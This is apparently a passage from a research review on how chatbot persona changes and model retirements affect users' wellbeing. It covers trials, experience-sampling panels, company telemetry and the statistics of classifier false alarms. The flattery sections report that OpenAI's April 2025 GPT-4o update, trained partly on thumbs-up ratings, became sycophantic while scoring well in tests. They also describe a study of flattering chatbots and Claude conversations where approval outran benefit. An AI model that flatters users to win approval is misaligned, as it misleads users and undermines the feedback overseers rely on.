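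The two voices come closest to a persona comparison, since written instructions made one professional and the other expressive. Compared with text, both were associated with slightly less loneliness and less emotional dependence on the chatbot. The coefficients for loneliness were only 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free choice of topic. Text produced the most empathetic replies, even though the voices were more human.

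Even these small differences are uncertain, because the main analysis compares people who spent equal time with the chatbot. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and text for 4.4. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore keener than most of the text group, but is compared with typical users of the engaging voice. Matching people on time in this way partly undoes the random assignment. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse than it is. Comparing whole groups, regardless of time spent, avoids this problem.

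Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so the trial's best-known result, that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, doesn't come from random assignment. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same participants, found a larger change in whether they would choose a person or an AI to talk to about personal issues, which they were asked at the start and end. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics. People can evidently change whom they want to confide in before their scores on a loneliness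 scale change. But participants only said what they would do, and nobody checked whether they called their friends less.

### Flattery, companions and memory

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update because it considered the model's flattery harmful. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested flattery more directly than the earlier trials. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned chatbot or discussed personal dilemmas in twelve sessions with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. All three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of flattery.

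People who used the flattering version ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent as much time with others as before. The three versions didn't affect participants' emotional wellbeing differently. These results give OpenAI's decision some support, but the satisfaction measure was exploratory and the researchers chose dilemmas in which agreeing with the user was likely to be bad advice. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them. A lab that removes flattery should expect complaints even if the change benefits users.

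Other trials test whether having a companion chatbot is better than having none. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to text with Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with about 90 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their social lives, but the main scale for this counted both helpful and harmful effects, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean harm. In other studies, the results depended on what the chatbot was compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites one trial in which texting a randomly chosen person relieved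 loneliness more than texting a chatbot, and a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion felt better than those without it.

Many users who lose a model also lose a chatbot that was familiar with them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, tested how much that familiarity matters. For five days, 992 people sought relationship advice from a model that remembered their earlier sessions, one that had a profile of them from a questionnaire, or one that had no information about them. Personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice, but feelings of closeness depended more on repeated use. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect on most outcomes, and that people thought warm versions were more personalised even when they had no memory. But five days or four weeks of shared history is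 very little compared with a year. The DeepMind team also excluded anyone who missed a session, which could have removed people who left because they disliked the experience.

None of these trials compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, so they neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

### The people these trials leave out

Most participants had no existing attachment to a chatbot that they could lose. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, 72% had never used a companion chatbot. In the British trial, a third had used some AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. But Kirk and colleagues found that people who already used AI heavily felt 11 points sadder about finishing than people who rarely or never had. Warm, emotional conversations didn't seem to affect them differently from everyone else, though subgroup differences are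 hard to detect even in a trial of this size.

Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. The average participant in the OpenAI–MIT trial used ChatGPT for about two and a half hours over four weeks. Abbey, who told Semafor about her ChatGPT companion, had been spending 15 hours a day with it. Nobody knows whether effects grow in proportion to use, and researchers can't ethically assign people 15 hours a day to find out.

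An average can also hide groups that react differently. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Among the 944 people whose ratings they analysed, those who had wanted the AI rated it clearly above the human partner for empathy and enjoyment, but those who had wanted a person did not. An AI judge rated the chatbot's replies to both groups as equally empathetic, so the difference probably came from the participants rather than the replies.

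GPT-4o's last users were people who kept manually selecting it. A trial that randomly assigns members of the general public to the old or new model could find no average difference even if the new model were worse for those users. Researchers could detect this by asking participants which model they prefer before assigning one, then reporting the results separately for each preference.

None of these trials took away a companion a user had known for a long time, which is their largest gap. Asking existing users to give up AI for a few weeks comes closer, but they know they can have it back.

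### How many severe harms could a trial miss?

Participants in the British trial could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, and nobody used it for a serious harm. Suppose this means that there were no severe events among 2,026 people. If each person had a chance p of such an event, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)²⁰²⁶

This equals 5% when p is about 3/2026, which is where the 3/n rule for survey answers comes from. The result is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a severe event in up to 0.15% of people, or about 1,200 people if 800,000 were using GPT-4o. The true number could also be zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit.

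The limit rises to 0.37%, or about 3,000 of the 800,000, for the warm versions alone, because only 810 participants, about two-fifths, had one. Both figures also assume that the team would have learned of any severe event. Participants had no conversation open on Sundays, so a person in crisis then had no button to press, and 176 of the 1,996 people who began the conversations didn't complete the final survey.

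These limits apply to a month of using a persona. The trial gives no upper limit for the effect of losing a long-standing companion, because it included no one in that situation.

### Trials on a real change

A company can study that situation because it decides when people lose a model. Companies already divide users at random to see whether a new model keeps them engaged, and they could measure wellbeing the same way.

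One way is to stagger the removal. Suppose OpenAI had randomly split GPT-4o's users into three equal groups and removed the model from the first on 13 February 2026, the second on 13 March and the third on 13 April. In the second week of March, the first group would have been without it for almost a month while the others still had it. The difference in WHO-5 scores between the first group and the others would estimate the effect of the change on current users, with transition harm and the persona effect combined.

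To measure long-term effects, the company could let a small random group of users, perhaps 5%, keep the old model for a year. A staggered rollout can't measure these effects because nobody has the old model by mid-April. Early on, much of the gap between the group that kept the old model and everyone else would come from grief over losing it. If the grief fades, the gap remaining after a year would mostly be the effect of the persona. This would be the first good evidence on whether long-term users are better off with the new persona, which a trial of newcomers can't provide.

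In both designs, the groups read the same forums, a problem that drug trials mostly avoid. People still waiting to lose the model may already be miserable, which would make the removal look less harmful than it is. Those who lose it first may be angrier because others still have it, which would make the removal look more harmful than it is. Measuring wellbeing before the announcement helps with the first problem because it shows how far each group's wellbeing fell on hearing the news. The company should also contact people outside ChatGPT so that it can still reach those who cancel.

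A trial needs about 1,600 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in a severe harm from one in a thousand people to two in a thousand, it needs about 23,500 per group. Few universities could recruit that many people, but a company with 800,000 affected users might.

Help with the transition is easier to test than the removal itself. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared Reddit posts around 19 changes to companion platforms. When companies offered no support, such as an export tool or temporary access to the old version, the odds that a post expressed loneliness jumped by 49% more than when they did. The estimate is rough (interval 7% to 108%), and companies that offer such support may be more careful in other ways. In *No Time to Say Goodbye*, an experiment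 with only 26 participants, advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an AI companion disappeared.

A lab could offer help to a random half of the users who are losing a model. It shouldn't compare people who accept with people who decline, since the most attached are probably the likeliest to accept. It should compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and then calculate:

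effect on those who used the help = difference between the two halves / share who used it

If 20% of the half offered help use it, and that half scores 1 point higher on average on WHO-5 than the other half, the help raised its users' scores by 5 points on average. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored it and that nobody in the other half got the same help.

Some users will object if half of them get no help. The lab could instead help everyone and randomise the kind of help, which would also settle a disagreement. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how people experience the end of AI companions, recommends endings that guide users towards human relationships, but many users want to rebuild the companion somewhere else. Nobody has shown which approach leaves people better off six months later.

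### Experimenting on users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive posts in certain users' news feeds and some of the negative posts in others', to see whether the users' own posts would change. The experiment covered 689,003 people, none of whom knew about it. The effect was tiny. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The results caused a public outcry when they appeared in 2014. Facebook had treated acceptance of its general terms as consent, and the journal that published the study added an editorial expression of concern.

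Facebook's defenders argued that the company changed its feed all the time without asking anyone, and that the experiment merely measured the effects. The same defence could be made for staggering a model's removal by lottery. Removing a model from everyone on the same day exposes them all to any harm that follows and leaves no comparison group to measure it. It would be strange to let a company do that but forbid it to stagger the removal at random.

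The argument fails if the experiment makes someone worse off than the original plan would have. Facebook's users, for example, gained nothing from a gloomier feed. A lab can avoid this by letting everyone keep the old model until at least the announced date, so that the lottery only gives people extra time. It should tell users about the lottery, and it would still need their permission to survey them about their mental health or link the answers to their accounts. Extra time isn't a benefit if the old model is dangerous. OpenAI could not have justified leaving some people with the April 2025 version after deciding that it was harmful, but it could have randomised the help it offered users when withdrawing that version.

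Deliberately giving people a persona that may harm them requires many more safeguards. Kirk and colleagues had approval from ethics bodies at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, obtained informed consent, sent participants weekly information on sources of support or balanced news, and explained the research to them at the end. The DeepMind team ran a pilot, noticed that the model sometimes intensified the emotion in a conversation, and changed the model's instructions before the main trial. Participants could have their data deleted afterwards.

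Those participants were paid volunteers with no history with the chatbot. Someone who loves a companion may refuse to have its removal date set at random, and a trial that requires consent will then miss the people who are most important to study. The lab can still ask people who decline the trial to take the surveys, and report their results alongside the trial's. It should also decide in advance how much worse the first group would have to do before it stops the removal and restores the model. The lab would have to check this every week, so it needs a test that stays valid under repeated checking, like the betting method for forum posts.

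## Following the same people through panels and experience sampling

A lab that staggers a model's removal still has to decide how to measure wellbeing in each group. One questionnaire before the change and one after would show little of what happened in between. In a panel study, researchers survey the same people again after weeks or months. In experience sampling, which medical researchers call ecological momentary assessment, participants report their mood or activity once or several times a day.

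### How experience sampling works

For example, a participant's phone buzzes at one random time before 3 p.m. and another after, each time showing two or three questions that take less than a minute to answer. Random times keep people from preparing for the prompt and catch moments they wouldn't think to report. Fixed times, such as 9 p.m. every day, suit questions about the whole day, like how many people someone talked to. Two prompts a day for eight weeks give up to 112 ratings per person.

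With that many ratings, researchers can separate changes within a person from differences between people. *The Hitchhiker’s guide to longitudinal models* warns against confusing the two: people may take more risks when they are more stressed than usual, or stressed people may simply take more risks in general. For chatbot use, the model is

mood = a + W × (today's use − usual use) + B × usual use + u + e

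Here a is a constant, u is whatever else makes this person generally happier or unhappier than others, and e is whatever is particular to the moment. W describes change within a person, and B describes differences between people. Suppose mood runs from 0 to 100, use is measured in hours, W is +2 and B is −5. Each person's mood is then 2 points higher on days when they use the chatbot an hour more than usual, but people who average an hour more are 5 points unhappier. A one-off survey would show only that heavy users are less happy.

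To study a persona change, researchers replace hours of use with a marker that is 0 before the switch and 1 after it. W is then the average change in a person's mood. Age, disability and temperament can't explain the mood change because they are the same before and after, but other events around the same time could.

### What frequent prompts fix and what they don't

People report on the present, so their answers depend little on memory. A GPT-4o user would not have to recall in December how they had felt in July, as respondents to the community survey had to. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, count this among the method's main advantages, but they also describe how the quality of answers can decline as a study goes on. In one study they cite, the share of answers given too fast to be careful rose from 3% to 8% within a week.

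People also leave some surveys unanswered. Howard and Lamb (2023), in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, sent students 182 short surveys, and the response rate fell from 88.9% to 70% over the 14 weeks. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* found an average response rate of 78.6% across 23 studies, with wide variation. The moments people miss may differ from the ones they report, since someone might ignore a prompt because they are out with friends or crying.

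Experience sampling doesn't solve the problem of who enrols, and the burden of answering repeatedly may make it worse. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites a review, mostly of adults, in which 53% of the people approached agreed to take part, though only 12 of the 43 studies reported this figure. Participants who know that a study is about GPT-4o can also still slant their answers to help a cause, even across a hundred short surveys.

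Asking people how they feel can affect their answers. Stone and colleagues describe "initial elevation", in which people report stronger negative feelings in the first few prompts than later, for no apparent reason. If a study began just before a model change, its baseline would overstate negative feelings, and the change would look less harmful than it was. Repeated questions might also change the feelings themselves. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* found no general shift in mood over a week of prompts, though eight weeks could be different. A comparison group that answers the same prompts would correct for most of these effects, because they should be similar in both groups.

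### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined random assignment with daily prompts in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 sd more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. People in the 14-day group also reported more daily social interactions (0.15 sd), and the daily prompts showed this gap widening over the two weeks, which a single survey at the end would have missed. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. Emotional state didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the study period, when people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness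 was 0.16 sd.

The main result is fairly fragile. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 sd. About 26% of the one-day group didn't finish the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, who had $80 at stake rather than $5.71. If the one-day participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look larger than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted for dropout, but weighting can only correct for differences they recorded.

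The trial doesn't estimate the effect of a persona change. In the notation used earlier, with "none" for having no AI assistant, it measures

W(current, none) − W(current, current)

People still have a chatbot after a persona change. If they keep asking the new model for recipes instead of their relatives, this trial gives no reason to expect their loneliness to change. The trial also doesn't measure transition harm. Participants volunteered, knew when they would get AI back, and mostly used it for productivity. The trial excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably removed the people most attached to it. A lab would be misusing the trial if it cited the results as evidence that GPT-4o's users were better off without the model.

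The fall in loneliness was larger among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. AI may gradually become part of people's routines, so a four-week trial of newcomers could miss effects that take years to build up. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since people chose when to open their accounts. Either way, a lab should report results by how long people have had an account as well as by how many hours they use AI.

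### A year with companions

In an observational study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and those who were more engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing than their first scores would predict. These links were small. The path from early engagement through later engagement to wellbeing was only −0.02 or −0.03 in standardised units.

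Zhang and colleagues argue that AI companions take time away from other people, because heavy users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as engagement and wellbeing. The same pattern would appear if some people became depressed between the surveys, stopped seeing friends, and then turned to the app.

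The panel also lost 63% of its members, largely because many had left Prolific, the platform used to recruit them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences but couldn't adjust for what happened to people after the first survey.

They also couldn't find out whether Character.AI had changed its models during the study. A persona change could have made some participants lonelier, and no one outside the company could have known why. Even a company that ran no survey could help by publishing the dates of its updates.

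A year-long panel is better than a one-off survey for working out what came first, but it doesn't settle the question. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, in which intensive use went with lower wellbeing among people with few friends. Those people might have been unhappy before they found the app. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling disconnected. Folk and Dunn call the analyses exploratory and urge caution.

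Experience with social media suggests that such analyses can be far wrong. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran two large randomised trials for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* and also applied the usual non-experimental methods to the same data. The non-experimental results were biased in directions the researchers couldn't have predicted.

Panels give stronger evidence about the cause of a sudden change in mood than a gradual one. If hundreds of people report stable moods for a month and their moods then drop on the day a model disappears, few other causes could explain it. A slow decline over a year could have dozens of causes. A panel can also show who recovers and how quickly, which helps a lab decide when to offer support even if the size of the effect remains uncertain.

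### Mood before, during and after role play

Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, looked at what happens when people stop using a companion. They built a website with 500 characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. For seven days, 102 people in Australia who had used such companions before talked to the characters, then went without for a week. An emoji mood scale appeared three times a day, at login and after each five minutes of conversation. Participants also completed the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts) at the start, after one week and after two weeks.

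Mood generally rose during conversations. Depression scores fell during the week of chatting in two of the three groups that started with more depression, loneliness or anxiety. In one of these, the "Mild Distress" group, scores rose again in the week without the companion. Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can mask longer-term deterioration. Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm chatbots found a similar gap between momentary mood and emotional health after a month.

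The rebound is weak evidence, though. The group had 10 people. Deng and colleagues report Z = 1.05 with p = 0.040, but a Z of 1.05 corresponds to a p of about 0.29, so one of them must be wrong. People chosen for high scores also tend to score lower the next time anyway, and the study had no group without a companion to measure that drop. The PHQ-8 normally covers the previous two weeks, so the final score would include the week with the companion.

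The mood prompts couldn't fill this gap because they appeared only during conversations. They recorded nothing in the second week, when any distress at losing the companion would have shown up.

### No panel across GPT-4o's retirement

No published study appears to have measured the same users' wellbeing repeatedly before and after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. In March 2026, Keeman and Keeman knew of no study that had empirically tested the protesters' claims, and their own study tested models rather than people. Duchesne and Xu came closest, but sent both questionnaires before the removal. Zhao and colleagues started almost three months after it. A study that began now would have to ask people to remember how they felt in January.

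*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for users' wellbeing, recommends opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. It also recommends rerunning the same behavioural tests after each model update, which would help researchers match changes in users' mood to changes in the model.

### A panel for a planned change

OpenAI could have run such a panel in early 2026. It would have invited a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o in the previous month, and sent those who agreed two prompts a day from 15 to 28 January, before anyone knew about the retirement. After announcing it on 29 January, OpenAI would have continued the prompts through the notice period. On 13 February it would have removed GPT-4o from a random half of the panel. Both halves would have kept answering for six weeks, until 27 March, when the other half lost the model too.

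How many people would this take? To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 sd at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 × V

people. V is the variance of the scores being compared, with the variance between people's usual moods set to 1. A single rating varies much more than that, because it also depends on the moment. In a study of Long COVID patients, *Bidirectional Associations Between Autonomic Function, Sleep Quality, and Daily Fatigue*, lasting differences between people accounted for about 25% of the variance in daily fatigue ratings and 49% for energy. Suppose that the share for mood is a third. The variance from moment to moment is then 2, and the average of k ratings has

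V = 1 + 2/k

With one rating per person, V is 3 and each group needs about 4,700 people. If people get two prompts a day for six weeks and answer 75% of them, k is 63, V is 1.03 and each group needs about 1,620 people. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) makes the same point about business profits and household incomes, where taking several measurements close together averages out the noise.

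The baseline reduces the number further. If a person's usual mood in the first two weeks correlates at 0.7 with their usual mood over the following six, adjusting for the baseline ratings gives

V = (1 + 2/63) − 0.7² / (1 + 2/21) ≈ 0.58

or about 920 people per group. Simply subtracting each person's baseline from their later average would take about 1,140, because it also carries over the noise in the baseline.

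| Prompts per day | People per group, six-week average | People per group, first week only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 | 1,520 |
| 2 | 920 | 1,170 |
| 4 | 860 | 990 |

Going from two prompts a day to four hardly reduces the number of people needed for the six-week average, and it would probably make some of them drop out. A bad afternoon often leads to a bad evening, so the second rating adds little and the real saving is even smaller than the table shows. Frequent prompts are more useful in the first week, when distress at losing a model may be greatest. These figures depend on guesses, which a small pilot could replace with measurements. If the correlation between the two periods were 0.5, for example, two prompts a day would require about 1,260 people per group.

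Allowing for a fifth of the panel to drop out, OpenAI would need to recruit about 2,300 people. Together they would receive around 260,000 prompts, not counting the notice period. If one in twenty people accepted the invitation, OpenAI would have to invite 46,000.

Meta has already helped run a larger study. For the trials by Allcott and colleagues, it placed invitations in the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users, and 35,442 took part. People who left Facebook for six weeks were 0.06 standard deviations better off emotionally than those who left for one week, and the difference for Instagram was 0.04. The outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta couldn't block the results. But the findings apply only to people who would leave the platform for the money offered. A model-change panel wouldn't need to limit participation this way, since nobody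 would have to agree to give anything up earlier than planned.

If a persona change has effects as small as Facebook's, a panel with 920 people per group would probably miss them. Detecting an effect of 0.05 sd would take four times as many people. The panel could still show whether a minority did much worse than the average. Suppose that average mood fell by more than one sd from baseline for 6% of the people who lost GPT-4o in February and 4% of those who kept it. The removal would account for about 2 extra large falls per 100 people, though with groups of 920 that difference would be only borderline statistically significant. The daily ratings would also show whether the people with large falls had begun to recover by the sixth week.

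## Usage telemetry and what a company's own logs show

Usage telemetry, a company's records of what users do, covers everyone who used the product, while a panel covers only the people who agree to answer its prompts. Telemetry also covers the period before the company announced a change. But it records behaviour, and the same behaviour can be a sign of good or poor wellbeing.

| Kind of telemetry | What it records | What a fall after a persona change could mean |
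|---|---|---|
| Volume | Messages or minutes per user | People depend on the chatbot less, or no longer trust it with anything important |
| Retention | Share of users who come back after a week or a month | People have found better company, or have left in distress |
| Ratings | Thumbs up or down on an answer | The answers are worse, or they flatter less |
| Comparison tests | Any of the above, for users randomly given the old or new version | The new version caused the fall, which may still be good or bad |
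| Classifier labels | Automatic labels on conversations, such as "lonely" | Fewer people are lonely, or fewer tell this model about it |

An A/B test is a randomised trial, so it can show that a new version of a model caused a difference. But if the company measures only what people like and how much they use the model, the test can't show that the difference is good for them.

### An update that did well in its tests

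*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of its April 2025 GPT-4o update, describes how the company checks an update. Staff run the model on fixed sets of test questions, experts talk to it, and others test it for serious dangers. OpenAI then gives it to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained the April update. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on the test questions, and users in the comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that might have confirmed their concern. It gave more weight to the users' approval and launched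 the update. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

Ratings were a poor way to catch this problem because OpenAI had also used them in training. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are good for people. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback.

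OpenAI has since promised to block a launch on qualitative warnings alone, even when comparison tests look good. The April update shows that a few uneasy testers can be right when the ratings are wrong, but not how often this happens. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and without a count of those, nobody can say how much weight their unease deserves.

Anthropic found a similar gap between approval and benefit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with its chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a user will come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgment that isn't their own, or act against their values. Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People often rate advice before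 they know how it turns out, and some users later told Claude they regretted sending messages it had drafted. Approval can also fade, as it did for the warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

### How a classifier works, and how to check one

Companies try to measure wellbeing more directly with classifiers, programs that label conversations automatically. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 of them to study OpenAI's logs, alongside the trial with MIT. Each classifier is a written question, such as whether ChatGPT's message used a pet name like "honey", which a language model answers with yes, no or unsure. The system starts with five broad questions, on subjects such as loneliness and dependence, and runs a narrower question only after a yes to a related broad one. This saves computing but misses relevant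 conversations that the broad questions fail to flag.

People check a classifier by hand-labeling a sample of the conversations it classified. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of genuine cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are genuine.

Published checks can be less strict than they sound. Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe ones. An earlier screening step had also discarded a little over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems.

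Human labels are uncertain too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a classifier that copied one clinician perfectly would disagree with another on about a quarter of replies. Judging users may be no easier than judging replies. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 post that signs of risk can be spread across many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

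### Why most flags for a rare problem are false alarms

Suppose 0.15% of a million weekly users are planning suicide, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or 12%, are genuine. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of the people who aren't planning suicide, but that group is so large that the false flags outnumber the genuine ones. For half the flags to be right, specificity would have to be about 99.86%.

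A company that published the flagged share would report 1.13%, more than seven times the true figure. If it knows the classifier's error rates, it can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction gives (0.011335 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.0015, which is right. But a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. With the same flagged share, the true share would be 0.04% if specificity were 98.9% and 0.26% if it were 99.1%. People would have to label about 38,000 harmless cases to know specificity to within 0.1 percentage points.

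People can measure precision directly by reading a random sample of the flagged cases. Finding the missed cases is much harder, because a reader would have to check about 6,600 unflagged users to find one.

OpenAI also notes, in a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It did not publish its classifiers' sensitivity or specificity with those estimates, so outsiders can't tell how well it corrected for false alarms.

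Heavy users also get more false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, a person who has one conversation a week has a 1% chance of being falsely flagged that week, but a person who has 20 has an 18% chance. Heavy users would then appear more distressed even if they weren't. Phang and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring the share of each person's conversations that a classifier flagged. In the trial, though, a single flagged message was enough to flag a conversation, which made false alarms more likely in long ones. They acknowledged this and adjusted for it in a separate analysis.

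On ChatGPT, signs of acute distress can trigger OpenAI's routing, so a false alarm can cause a persona change. If the system were as accurate as the classifier in the example, almost nine in ten of the people it switched would not be planning suicide. Some might be writing a sad story or asking how to help a friend. Failing to notice a suicidal person is far worse than an unwanted switch, so a lab may be right to accept many false alarms. But it should count them as a harm, especially if they keep happening to the same people.

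### What OpenAI found about emotional use

Phang and colleagues focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They classed anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest voice users on any day as a "power user" and compared this group with a random sample of other voice users. Neither group therefore represents ChatGPT's users in general. Classifiers labelled over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them.

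Emotional use was concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly used English, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

The study also contained an early sign of transition harm. In November 2024, nine months before OpenAI first removed GPT-4o, 4,076 users answered a pop-up survey. Both groups seemed sensitive to changes in ChatGPT, such as its voice or personality, and power users reported slightly more distress about them. People whose conversations contained more emotional cues also tended to report more distress. A lab could therefore use its logs to predict who will find a change hardest. But the link between logs and answers rests on only about 400 people, who chose to take the survey, and the pop-up appeared only on the website, although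 Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

Logs alone can mislead because users choose which features and models they use. In a preliminary sample, voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But in the trial, which assigned voice at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that speaking makes people more emotional. They concluded that people who want emotional contact tend to choose voice. A comparison of GPT-4o's logs with GPT-5's after August 2025 would have the same problem, since everyone still using GPT-4o had chosen it.

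Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over about three months. Emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, but increased for a small number of people. The logs couldn't show whether ChatGPT or something else in the users' lives had caused those increases.

### What each percentage is a percentage of

Companies' best-known figures have different denominators. OpenAI published its estimates of mental health emergencies in October 2025 and its GPT-4o figure when it announced the model's retirement. The companionship figure comes from another OpenAI study, which Dai and colleagues quote. The Claude figures come from Sharma and colleagues and from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026).

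| What the company counted | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | ChatGPT users active in a given week |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a given week |
| Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | ChatGPT messages |
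| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a given week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | ChatGPT messages |
| Companionship or social and emotional issues | 1.9% | ChatGPT messages |
| Choosing GPT-4o | 0.1% | ChatGPT users, each day |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% | Claude conversations in one week of December 2025 |
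| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Claude conversations in the same week |
| Requests for personal guidance | About 6% | Claude conversations in March and April 2026, one per user |

The Decoder calculated that about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, 1.2 million show signs of suicidal planning, and 1.2 million show signs of emotional dependence. These groups overlap. The number of users who show signs of emotional dependence over a year could be 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, or many times higher. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people who are already unwell use it too.

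The 1.9% figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many people send social and emotional ones. If 1,000 users each send 100 messages a week, the 1,900 social and emotional messages could come from 19 people who write about nothing else, or from 950 people who send two each. OpenAI's researchers also gave each message a single topic, so a question about dinner to an AI companion could count as cooking.

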